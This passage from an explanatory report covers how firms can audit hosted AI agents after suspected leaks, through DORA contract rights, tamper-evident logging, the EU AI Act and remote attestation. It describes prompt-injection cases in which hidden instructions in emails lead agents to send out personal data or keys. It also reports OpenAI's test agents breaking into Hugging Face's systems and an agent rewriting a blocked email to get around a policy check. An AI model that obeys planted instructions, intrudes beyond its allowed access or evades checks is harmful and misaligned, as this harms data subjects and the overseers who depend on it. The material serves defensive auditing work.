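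Article 28 makes the insurer fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations, even when it buys services from others. Before signing a contract, it must assess the risks and investigate the vendor. It must keep a register of all its technology contracts, which its regulator can demand to see. It must also be able to end a contract if the vendor seriously breaches it, or if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the vendor keeps data confidential. A flaw like ShadowLeak might justify ending the contract, especially if the vendor was slow to fix it.

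Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. Some of its terms apply to every technology service, including one that requires the vendor to help when an incident related to its service occurs, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. This is firmer than the "reasonable assistance" in OpenAI's standard terms, because the vendor can't set the price during an incident. The vendor could still argue that it owes no help until someone shows that an incident occurred.

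The contract must also name the regions or countries where the vendor and its subcontractors will process data, and the vendor must give notice before changing them. An insurer might struggle to name these locations for an agent that searches the web through a service like Microsoft's Web IQ, whose public terms don't specify where searches are sent.

Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Paying claims would probably count, but drafting the staff newsletter would not. For these functions the contract has to cover the following:

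| Subject | What the contract must provide | Use after a suspected agent leak |
|---|---|---|
| Access and inspection | Unrestricted rights for the insurer, an auditor it appoints and its regulator, which no other contract term may impede | Examine the vendor's records and question its staff |
| Testing | The vendor takes part in the insurer's threat-led penetration tests | Send the agent realistic malicious emails |
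| Subcontracting | Whether the vendor may pass on critical parts of the service, and on what conditions | Find out which companies handled the data |
| Exit | A transition period in which the vendor keeps the service running | Leave without halting claims payments |

Of DORA's requirements, threat-led penetration tests could best address hidden instructions. The testers imitate real attackers and try to get into live systems, so they could tailor a malicious email to the insurer's agent, as Radware did with Deep Research. But DORA requires only some financial firms to run these tests, and the testers would have to decide to include the agent.

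Article 29 requires the insurer to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service properly. An agent vendor that uses a separate model provider, search service and cloud host already has three subcontractors. If the insurer can't find out what each of them records, it has a legal reason to choose a simpler service.

The insurer also has to plan and test its exit, including how it will get its data back. For an agent, a sensible plan would also include cancelling every access token, since stolen tokens can keep working after the vendor's servers are shut down, as they did at Context.ai.

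Standard terms can conflict with these rights. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says in *Audit frequency limitations* (2025) that a customer may agree to cap the number of audits, for example at one a year, but the vendor may not impose a cap. Even under an agreed cap, the customer must be able to carry out an extra audit when it needs to, for instance if it doubts that the vendor is performing the contract properly. An insurer that wanted OpenAI's agent to handle claims would therefore need to negotiate better terms than the standard ones.

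### The argument over on-site audits

Vendors have three main objections to inspections. One server may process data for thousands of customers, so an inspector could see other companies' secrets. Showing outsiders how the defences work could help attackers, as Microsoft argued in its dispute with the European Commission. Inspections would also take a lot of time. If 3,000 financial firms each sent a team for three days a year, the vendor would have to host an average of about 25 teams every day of the year.

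DORA addresses the first objection by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. For instance, the vendor could search its logs while the auditor watches and show only the insurer's entries. But some vendors may also face legal restrictions. In *DORA 134*, a question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, someone said that Finnish law prevents telecom operators from giving customers the access DORA requires. EIOPA lists the question as rejected, so the operators can't rely on it for an exemption.

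Pooled audits cut much of the cost. Several customers of the same vendor appoint one team, share the bill and receive the findings. If the 3,000 firms formed groups of 50, the vendor would host 60 inspections, taking 180 team-days instead of 9,000. The European Commission's rules allow both pooled audits and pooled penetration tests. A pool can afford specialists in prompt injection whom a small insurer could not afford alone. But it will tend to examine what its members have in common, so if only one insurer suspects a leak, it may need its own audit.

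Vendors would often prefer to provide a SOC 2 report, and the Commission's rules allow a firm to use certificates and audit reports where appropriate. However, the firm must not rely on them alone over time, and it must keep the right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its own discretion. This is a reasonable compromise because most customers can use the report for routine checks, and any customer can still investigate when the report isn't enough.

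Customers also reply that vendors' failures already seriously harm them. In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of the US bank JPMorgan Chase, wrote that "software as a service", in which vendors run software on their own servers, was "quietly enabling cyber attackers" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*). CPOstrategy (2025) quotes him saying that the bank's suppliers had suffered "a number of incidents within their environments" since 2022. According to Shashoua (2025), in *Third-Party Risk Alarm*, people were still discussing the letter well after that spring's RSA security conference.

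Opet's employer would benefit if suppliers paid for more security, and "a number of incidents" is too vague to check. But regulators' data also support Opet's claim. The first annual report under DORA shows that third parties caused a third of technology failures at financial firms, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Those failures include outages as well as leaks.

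JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (last revised in December 2025) sets out the minimum security controls the bank expects of its suppliers. A vendor that wants the bank's business has a strong reason to accept them. Most customers need a law to get similar terms, and outside finance they generally have only the GDPR's audit right, which doesn't extend to trade secrets.

### Direct supervision, and the missing AI companies

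DORA also lets EU regulators inspect certain vendors directly. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate a vendor as critical if its failure could disrupt the financial system, important firms depend on it, and those firms would find it hard to replace. One of the authorities then becomes the vendor's lead overseer.

They designated the first 19 vendors in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither has been added since, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown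 interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable. DORA also lets a company apply for designation itself and requires a decision within six months.

Microsoft and Google sell agents too, so their customers may already benefit. The overseer concentrates on services that support financial firms' critical or important functions, but can examine others where necessary. It could therefore examine Copilot if banks used it for important work. If OpenAI or Anthropic runs an agent on servers rented from a designated cloud host, the overseer can inspect the host but has no such power over the agent's vendor.

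The overseer can examine and copy a critical vendor's records, question its staff, enter its premises and request records of data traffic. If the vendor doesn't cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A vendor with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year averages €10 million a day, so it would pay at most €100,000 a day, or about €18 million over six months. The overseer can use the penalty to make a vendor cooperate with the investigation and report on its response to security recommendations, but not to punish it for rejecting them.

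These powers are weaker outside the EU. To inspect premises in the United States, the overseer needs the vendor's consent, and the American authorities must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. If an insurer's agent runs on American servers, the overseer may have to rely on the documents the vendor supplies.

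Direct supervision doesn't relieve the insurer of its own duties, and the insurer may still not get answers to its questions. The overseer sends its recommendations to the vendor and to the national regulators of the vendor's customers, and it has no duty to investigate one customer's suspected leak. Still, if it persuaded a vendor to record every address its agents open, all the vendor's customers would benefit, the furniture shop as much as the insurer.

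### What an inspection can find out about one run

Suppose the insurer's agent reads a malicious email at 14:02 on 3 March and sends a claimant's bank details to the attacker's website by 14:08. The insurer becomes suspicious in June, and its auditors arrive at the vendor's offices in July.

They can check whether the agent's software restricts outgoing addresses, when the vendor introduced the restriction, and who could switch it off. Internal messages and incident records may show that engineers knew of the weakness, and how long they took to respond to earlier alerts. Evidence like this, which the ICO found at Capita, could help the insurer prove gross negligence and so avoid a liability cap.

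None of that establishes what happened between 14:02 and 14:08. As Zhao explains, an agent's configuration shows what it could do, but establishing what it did requires a record of the run. If the agent could open any address in March, it could have leaked the data in those six minutes, but that doesn't show that it did. DORA gives the insurer a right to see the vendor's records, but Article 30 doesn't list a record of every web request among the things a vendor must keep. If the vendor never made one, or deleted it after 30 days, the insurer can't get it even with unrestricted access.

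The auditors could give the agent the same email again and see whether it leaks the data. A leak would show that the attack works, but if the agent refuses, they have learned little about what happened in March, because the vendor may have changed the model since then, and an agent can respond differently to the same input even if the model is unchanged.

If the vendor kept the record, no site visit is needed. One of the vendor's engineers could search for the insurer's requests from 3 March and send the result the same day. The insurer can test this in advance by having the agent open a harmless page on a website the insurer controls, noting the time, and asking the vendor a month later to produce the request. If the vendor can't find a request when it knows the exact minute and address, it is unlikely to find one that an attacker tried to hide.

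## What a log must record for a customer to trace a leak

Different companies may hold different parts of an incident's records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies had detailed records but did not connect them until a week after the intrusion ended.

### Who knew what in the Hugging Face intrusion

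The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack, and that the company analysed more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the attacker had touched. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agents.

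OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in its research systems on 19 July, but nothing yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected. OpenAI (2026) confirmed publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

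The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, relying on press reports, wrote that OpenAI made the connection on the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI's report dates only the alert to that weekend. OpenAI also concedes in the report that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees an agent's harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the vendor has logs linked to accounts but no efficient way to find the right session. The paper proposes putting distinctive text, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asking the vendor to search its logs from a short period for that text. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator was not trying to avoid detection, but it requires the vendor to keep the logs and agree to search them.

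This was not a leak from a product that Hugging Face had bought, and OpenAI says it did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face had its own logs because the agents entered its systems, so it had more evidence than the furniture shop in the earlier example would have. The stranger who received the 400 shoppers' names and addresses won't share any records, so the vendor's log must be enough to explain the leak on its own.

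### One log entry, field by field

Lowenstein Sandler expects that after an incident involving an agent, regulators, insurers and customers will ask which system acted, under whose authority and with what permissions. The table shows a hypothetical log entry that the shop could use to answer these questions. In this version of the example, the agent read 1,500 customer records and sent out 400 of them.

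| Field | Sample value | What the shop can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 17, customer service | Whose request and permissions the agent was using |
| Agent and model version | Delivery agent 3.2, model of 12 February | Whether the leak happened before or after a fix |
| Instruction source | Employee's request, and email 8841 from an outside sender | Whether an outsider could have influenced the agent |
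| Data read | 1,500 customer records, listed by number | How many people the leak could have affected at most |
| Tool | Browser | How the data left |
| Full arguments | The complete request, including 400 names and addresses | Which data left |
| Recipient | The website that received the request, after any redirects | Who has the data |
| Time | 1 March, 10:42:07 UTC | Which entries in other companies' logs belong to the same event |
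| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed to this transfer |

Arguments are the details an agent gives a tool, such as the text of an email or the address of a web page. Without them, the shop would know only that its agent had read 1,500 records and then contacted an unfamiliar website. It would have to warn all 1,500 people or guess which ones to warn. Even when the log includes the arguments, the list of data read is useful because an attacker can tell the agent to scramble the data before sending it. The shop might then be unable to read the request, but it would still know the largest number of people who could be affected.

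The instruction source is the hardest field to fill in. The vendor's software can record what the model had read, but not which sentence made it act. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that records of agents' work show what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator therefore has to infer the cause, which would be easy here if email 8841 contained a hidden instruction naming the website listed in the recipient field.

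An approval field can also mislead. In Zhao's invented example, an employee clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window and the agent emails a document to an outsider. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of permission for that email. The click shows only that the agent's software registered a confirmation under the employee's account. A better record would name the recipient, identify the exact attachment, and come from a system the agent doesn't control, though it still wouldn't show whether the employee understood what they were approving.

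A log must record failed attempts as well as completed actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell a routine message from a successful attempt to get around the rules.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the log cannot show whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it has. For example, a million entries that omit recipients can't show whether an agent emailed only approved suppliers.

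Zhao found this gap in a draft standard published in September 2026 by a working group of the IETF, an internet standards body. The draft lists seven fields that an agent's audit record must contain at minimum. They include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a vendor could meet the minimum by recording "send email" without the recipient. The draft may still change, and it creates no legal duty. OWASP, a software security foundation, recommends logging these arguments, and the sample entry in Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation includes a tool's exact inputs.

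### Detecting changes to a log

After a leak, a vendor that faces a large claim has a motive to alter its log. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If someone changes one character of the data, the hash comes out completely different. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

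hash of entry 58 = H(contents of entry 58 + hash of entry 57)

H is the hash function. Suppose entry 57 records the request to the stranger's website, and somebody later replaces the stranger's address with the courier's. The hash of entry 57 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 58. To hide the edit, that person has to recalculate every entry from 58 to the end of the log. A vendor that controls the whole log can do this quickly.

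A vendor can digitally sign log entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signed text hasn't changed. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a rewritten log, but the vendor can. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), presenting a new system for recording agents' work in *NovaFabric*, concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

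To catch the vendor altering the log, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the vendor sends the shop the hash of entry 100 on 1 March. If the vendor rewrites entry 57 in April, the shop can see that the recalculated hash of entry 100 differs from its copy. With a common type of hash, the checkpoint is only 64 characters long. It doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so the vendor could give every customer a checkpoint for a shared log.

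A checkpoint protects only the entries the vendor wrote before it. In this example, the vendor could have altered the entry between 10:42, when the data left, and the 11:00 checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would shorten that period.

### Requests that never reached the log

None of these techniques can reveal an event that the software never logged. If the vendor's software writes no entry for the request to the stranger's website, the hash chain is still unbroken, the signatures are valid and the checkpoints match. Copilot's audit log had a similar gap when it omitted file names. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain detected none, but a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

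Checking an agent's log for missing actions requires a second record that the agent doesn't write. An auditor compares the two, looking for actions that appear in only one. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The firm then knows that either the agent's log is incomplete or someone else used the account, but it needs another record to find out which.

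The shop can get a second record of emails from its mail provider. To get one for web requests, every request would have to pass through a gateway that keeps its own log. Zhao treats a gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when a firm checks its own agent, but it gives the shop weaker evidence because the vendor employs both teams. A gateway run by the vendor's cloud host would be more convincing. The host could usually see which server received each encrypted request and when, though not the contents. With those two facts, the shop could show that its agent had contacted the stranger's website.

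A vendor's claim that nothing leaked is much harder to support than to disprove. Suppose the vendor tells the shop that no data went to an unapproved website in March. One genuine log entry of such a transfer would disprove the claim. To support it, the vendor needs evidence that the log captured every request and that every request went to an approved site. If that evidence is missing and no entry contradicts the claim, Zhao would call the claim "undecidable" and have the auditor name the missing record. A customer could apply this test to Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers.

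### Whether vendors can keep such records

The evidence so far suggests that recording every action in full would slow a vendor's agents only slightly. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a tool that checks each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain.

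The whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. An agent that made 100 tool calls would therefore finish about a second later than usual, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond once. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured a smaller delay, about 174 microseconds per request, for a system that checks agents' identities and permissions and logs the actions it allows. Their test was a simulation, and the requests did not cross a real network.

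Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly stopped about 1 in 80 harmless calls. The attacks came from a prepared set, so the test doesn't show how well Aegis would stop attackers who adapt, as Radware's researchers did. The timing results matter more for logging.

Nian and colleagues think an audit needs a record that shows what the agent did, covers the whole run, contains enough information to check whether the rules were followed, identifies who was responsible, and is protected against alteration. Aegis only partly meets the requirement on responsibility, because it records which component made a call but not the full chain of agents that passed the task along. If the shop's agent had delegated the delivery query to a second agent, the log might name only the second one.

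Nian and colleagues also describe a way to recover some information when logs are missing. The method subtly adjusts each agent's choice of words so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. This might show which of several agents wrote a harmful email, but the shop couldn't use it to find out where a web request went.

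Many vendors build their agents on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which offer their own logging tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that none of the three signs or hash-chains its records of individual model calls. Amazon can verify CloudTrail, its log of requests to its services, but this check doesn't cover the prompts and responses in an agent's run. Each provider's records are also tied to its own platform, so a customer that uses several platforms would have to piece a run together from different systems. Eleven popular tools for tracing agents' work also lacked tamper-evident storage, according to their documentation in June 2026.

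NovaFabric is meant to fill these gaps. It saves each run as a portable file, signs the file, adds a timestamp from a trusted service, and enters it in a log that only allows additions. An investigator can then replay the run using the model's saved responses, so later changes to the model would not affect the replay. Such changes could have misled the insurer's auditors in the earlier example.

In tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering tried and recorded every model call and tool call it was expected to. But it captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence the test scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. Replay worked without contacting a live model in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to the end. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the software as experimental, and no outside party has yet tried to verify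 one of its files. The results show that a vendor could build a better log than the cloud providers offer, but they don't show that a finished one is ready to install today.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that tracks furniture deliveries isn't high-risk, so the shop has to rely on its contract and the GDPR.

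Suppose instead that a recruitment agency uses a hosted agent to rank applicants. Under Article 12, the system must allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to help identify risks and let people monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't require an agent's log to include the recipient of a web request. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

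Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs under that organisation's own control. The agency would therefore have to keep the logs it had downloaded, but it wouldn't break Article 26(6) by lacking a record that existed only on the vendor's servers. Article 26(6) also doesn't entitle the agency to a copy of that record.

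The distinction makes sense because only the vendor can build logging into its software. The customer can at most switch on, download and store the records the vendor offers. But under Article 25, a customer that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can become the provider and take on the vendor's duties. If the agency did this with an ordinary office agent, it might have to guarantee logging in software it didn't write.

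These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, an amending regulation postponed them from their original dates of August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. According to Zhao, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Two technical standards on AI logging, one international and one European, were close to completion in September 2026, so the delay leaves time to finish them. If they require logs to record who received the data, those logs could help settle more disputes than logs that meet only Article 12.

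### Logs as a second copy of the data

The more useful a log is for tracing a leak, the more damage it can do if it leaks. The sample entry contains the same 400 names and addresses that went to the stranger. Someone who stole the vendor's log could get these and the data from every legitimate request without tricking the agent.

The logs in the Hugging Face case contained attack commands and referred to stolen credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials from leaving its systems. A small business would probably have to send its logs to an outside investigator, which would create another copy to protect.

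Detailed logs also record what employees ask and when, which raises the same privacy concern the EDPS had about Microsoft's activity records. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data, including data in logs, to what they need, so a vendor can't keep everything forever just because it might be useful one day.

Storage itself costs little. If the shop's agent made 2,000 tool calls a day and each entry took 5 kilobytes, a year of logs would come to about 3.65 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

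Logging a hash of the data instead of the data itself can reduce the risk. In Zhao's sample entries, a hash identifies each email attachment. If the shop still has the original file, it can calculate the file's hash and confirm that this exact file left. But the match fails if the agent changed even one character before sending the file, and an attacker can easily tell it to do so. Hashes also protect short pieces of data poorly, because someone who steals the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches.

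Another option is to remove secrets from the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system adds a signed statement that it has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. In a test, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. But names and addresses are harder to find automatically than passwords and access keys, which often have a recognisable format. Removing the addresses would also destroy the shop's best evidence of whose data had leaked.

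A better compromise is to store the parts of each entry separately. The vendor could keep the time, tool, recipient and record numbers for a year or more, since they contain little personal data. It could encrypt the full arguments with a key that only the customer holds, and delete them after six months. If the customer lost the key, nobody could read the arguments. On learning of a new attack, the vendor could search the recipients in every customer's entries for the attacker's website without decrypting anything. It could then alert the affected customers, who could decrypt their own entries to see whom to warn.

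## Remote attestation: proving what software ran on the vendor's servers

A log is only as reliable as the software that writes it. If a vendor says its agent records every web request, the customer normally has to trust the vendor. Remote attestation lets the customer check remotely which software a server is running, using a statement signed by the server's hardware.

### How the check works

Suppose the furniture shop's vendor says its servers run version 3.2 of the agent, which blocks requests to unapproved websites and logs the rest. The shop's computer can check this before sending an employee's question.

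The server needs a processor that can set aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the vendor's administrative tools. As software loads into the area, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called a measurement. Often the hardware measures only a small first program, which measures the next program before starting it, and so on up to the agent.

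The shop's computer sends the server a fresh random number. The server creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the processor signs a statement with a secret key of its own:

signed statement = Sign(measurement + random number + hash of the server's public key)

The computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that a genuine chip produced it. The random number must be the one the computer just sent, or the server could be replaying an old statement. The public key must match the hash, or somebody in between could have substituted their own key. The computer then compares the measurement with the one published for version 3.2. If everything matches, it sets up an encryption key with the server and sends the question encrypted so that only the measured software can read it. If the vendor had changed a single line of the program, the measurement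 would differ and the computer would send nothing.

A match between the hash the server reports and the hash of the published software shows that the server runs that software. Someone still has to find out what the software does, and a customer such as a furniture shop won't do that itself.

### What Apple publishes and what outsiders found

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only servers the device has checked can read it. A server passes only if the measurement of its software appears in a public log, and Apple can't remove a release from that log without detection. The servers delete each request after answering it. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging so that its staff could not copy users' data,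 even during an outage.

Apple promises to publish the software behind each measurement within 90 days of adding the measurement to the log, or sooner in some cases. A device may therefore trust software that no outsider has yet inspected. But Apple could not later deny having released it, because the log entry would remain.

Researchers can download the programs, run them on a Mac with minor modifications, and look for flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* adds that the company has released source code for some key components and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

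Flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's source code into the exact programs that run on the servers, so they can't confirm that the two match. This is a fair point about the source code, but the measurements cover the finished programs, which researchers can examine directly, though more slowly than source code.

In July 2026 this openness exposed a serious flaw in the software that sets up a PCC server as it starts. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, found it using Apple's research tools. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to write files with full privileges and redirect the server's operational data to a machine outside Apple's control. One function that should have checked part of the setup was empty in the published source code. Apple paid Selmanaj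 $150,000, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

The flaw was in Apple's official software, so a device that compared measurements could not have detected it. But an outsider found it without access to Apple's servers. Radware had to experiment to discover that OpenAI's Deep Research could open any web address. If OpenAI had published that software, researchers could have looked for the missing restriction in the code.

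### Spreading trust across several companies

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where it runs on Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. The Google Cloud servers handle the most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. InfoQ (2026) describes the change as an expansion rather than a migration, because Apple's own servers continue to run.

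The customer now depends on more companies, but those companies can also check one another. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that components that could leak user data need attestations that trace back to at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or compromised manufacturer should not be able to approve a false server alone. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service. It planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

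Verification in Google's own system, Private AI Compute, relies much more on Google. The system launched in November 2025 and serves features on Pixel phones. An iPhone compares a PCC server's measurement with the public log itself, but a Pixel phone checks that the server can use a particular secret key. Google's internal systems let the server use that key only after checking its attestation.

Google says that users' data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), found strong protection against a rogue employee. It also found that Google as a whole could still extract the data by having its internal systems approve a modified server that copied the data elsewhere. The review took 100 working days in all and did not cover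 the AMD-based platform that part of the system runs on.

Anderson and colleagues think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because the model has to work on readable data and whoever designs the hardware could build in a way to copy that data. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they can handle only simple tasks, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks do.

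Google publishes hashes of the programs its servers run. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says future releases will also let outside experts inspect the attestations. Until they can, the system is better at protecting users from Google's employees than at providing evidence against Google. The furniture shop would need that kind of evidence in a dispute with its vendor.

### What businesses can buy

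PCC and Private AI Compute serve people's phones and computers, and the shop can't use either as a hosted agent connected to its mailbox. Similar products for business agents appeared in June 2026. OPAQUE (2026) announced a platform that lets a company "prove what its AI actually did", and in its slides it promises hardware-signed proof of what ran, where it ran and which rules the system enforced. Anjuna (2026) launched a hardware-protected layer that governs how agents behave.

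These are the sellers' own descriptions. The products are mainly for companies that run agents, so the shop would benefit only if its vendor adopted one and let customers check the proofs. A shop that uses ChatGPT or Copilot should ask whether the vendor offers attestation for the agent itself, not only for some of the servers it runs on.

Vendors can also build such a service from parts that cloud companies sell. Google Cloud says it wants to make confidential computing, its name for this kind of protected processing, available across its infrastructure. A larger customer could instead run attested AI on its own hardware, and Red Hat sells software for this. The customer would also control the network and could log outgoing requests itself, but it would have to buy and maintain the machines.

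### Omega: attesting the tools, rules and records as well

Proving which model ran is not enough, because most of an agent's risk comes from what it does with tools. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research prototype that also covers the agent's program, the customer's rules and the record of the agent's actions.

In Omega's design, the agent has no network connection of its own. Every request to use a tool or contact another agent goes through a separate component, which checks it against the rules and forwards or blocks it. The rules can limit which services the agent contacts, what it sends them and how often, and can require a person's approval. For example, the furniture shop might allow the browser to open only the courier's website and require an employee to approve every email.

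Omega records the agent's actions and the decisions on its requests in a tamper-evident log. It encrypts the entries and numbers them with a counter, which reveals whether someone has replaced the log with an older copy. When the agent finishes, the customer receives the result, the relevant part of the log, and a signed report. The report contains measurements of the model, the agent's program, the customer's request and rules, and the result. Bodea and colleagues used automated software to prove that a customer who accepts this report has a result from a genuine Omega system, assuming the attestation hardware works correctly.

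The rules were tested on five kinds of attack, including a hidden instruction for the agent to email secret access keys to a stranger. The attacks succeeded in about 98 per cent of cases without the rules and in none with them.

This tests the enforcement well, but it is weak evidence about whether customers would write the right rules, because the researchers knew each attack in advance and wrote a rule to stop it. The agents also used simulated tools. In one attack, a hidden instruction added $1,000 to a $125 payment. Omega asked the user to confirm the transfer, so the defence depended on the user noticing the wrong amount.

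The agents also did their jobs less well under attack, even with the rules in force. The table shows how often each model made the correct tool call for the user's task.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no rules | Attack, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The 71.2 per cent in the first row is worrying because nearly every attack on that model succeeded, so in most cases the agent must have done both what the user asked and what the attacker wanted. An employee who checked only whether the job was done would have seen nothing wrong.

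Omega slowed agents moderately. They took on average 36 per cent longer than in ordinary software containers, the lightest way to run them, and 7 per cent longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Checking a request against the rules took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took about 1.7 seconds to respond. Measuring and attesting the platform, model and agent took about 25 seconds, but the system can reuse most of that work, so each new request adds about 0.2 seconds.

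These figures come from an incomplete prototype. It lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate the agent from the component that enforces the rules, and the researchers tested it without the chain of measurements at start-up. They estimate that the barrier would slow agents by no more than 0.03 per cent, but nobody has yet shown the whole design working.

### Testing the idea on the furniture shop's leak

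If the vendor had been attesting the model and the agent's program when the shop's agent sent the 400 shoppers' addresses to the stranger, every check would have passed before and after the leak. This is because the attacker changed what the agent read, not the software it ran. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

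An attestation like that might help the vendor more than the shop. The vendor could prove that it ran exactly the software it had promised, and then point to the mailbox the shop had connected. How much the shop gains depends on what else the measured software includes.

| What the attestation covers | What happens to the addresses | What the shop can show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent | They reach the stranger | Which version ran |
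| Model, agent and a complete log of requests | They reach the stranger | Which version ran, what left and where it went |
| Model, agent, log and a rule that allows only the courier's website | The rule blocks the request | That the agent tried to send them and failed |

The rule has to be part of what the hardware measures. If the vendor keeps the list of approved websites in a separate settings file, it could add a website or switch the rule off without changing the measurement. Omega avoids this by including the customer's rules in the report on each run.

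Even an attested rule can let data through if an attacker exploits an approved service, as EchoLeak did with a trusted Microsoft domain. The rule also has to cover every route out of the protected area. If the agent passes the addresses to a browser on another server, that server needs an attestation too, or the shop will again know only part of the route.

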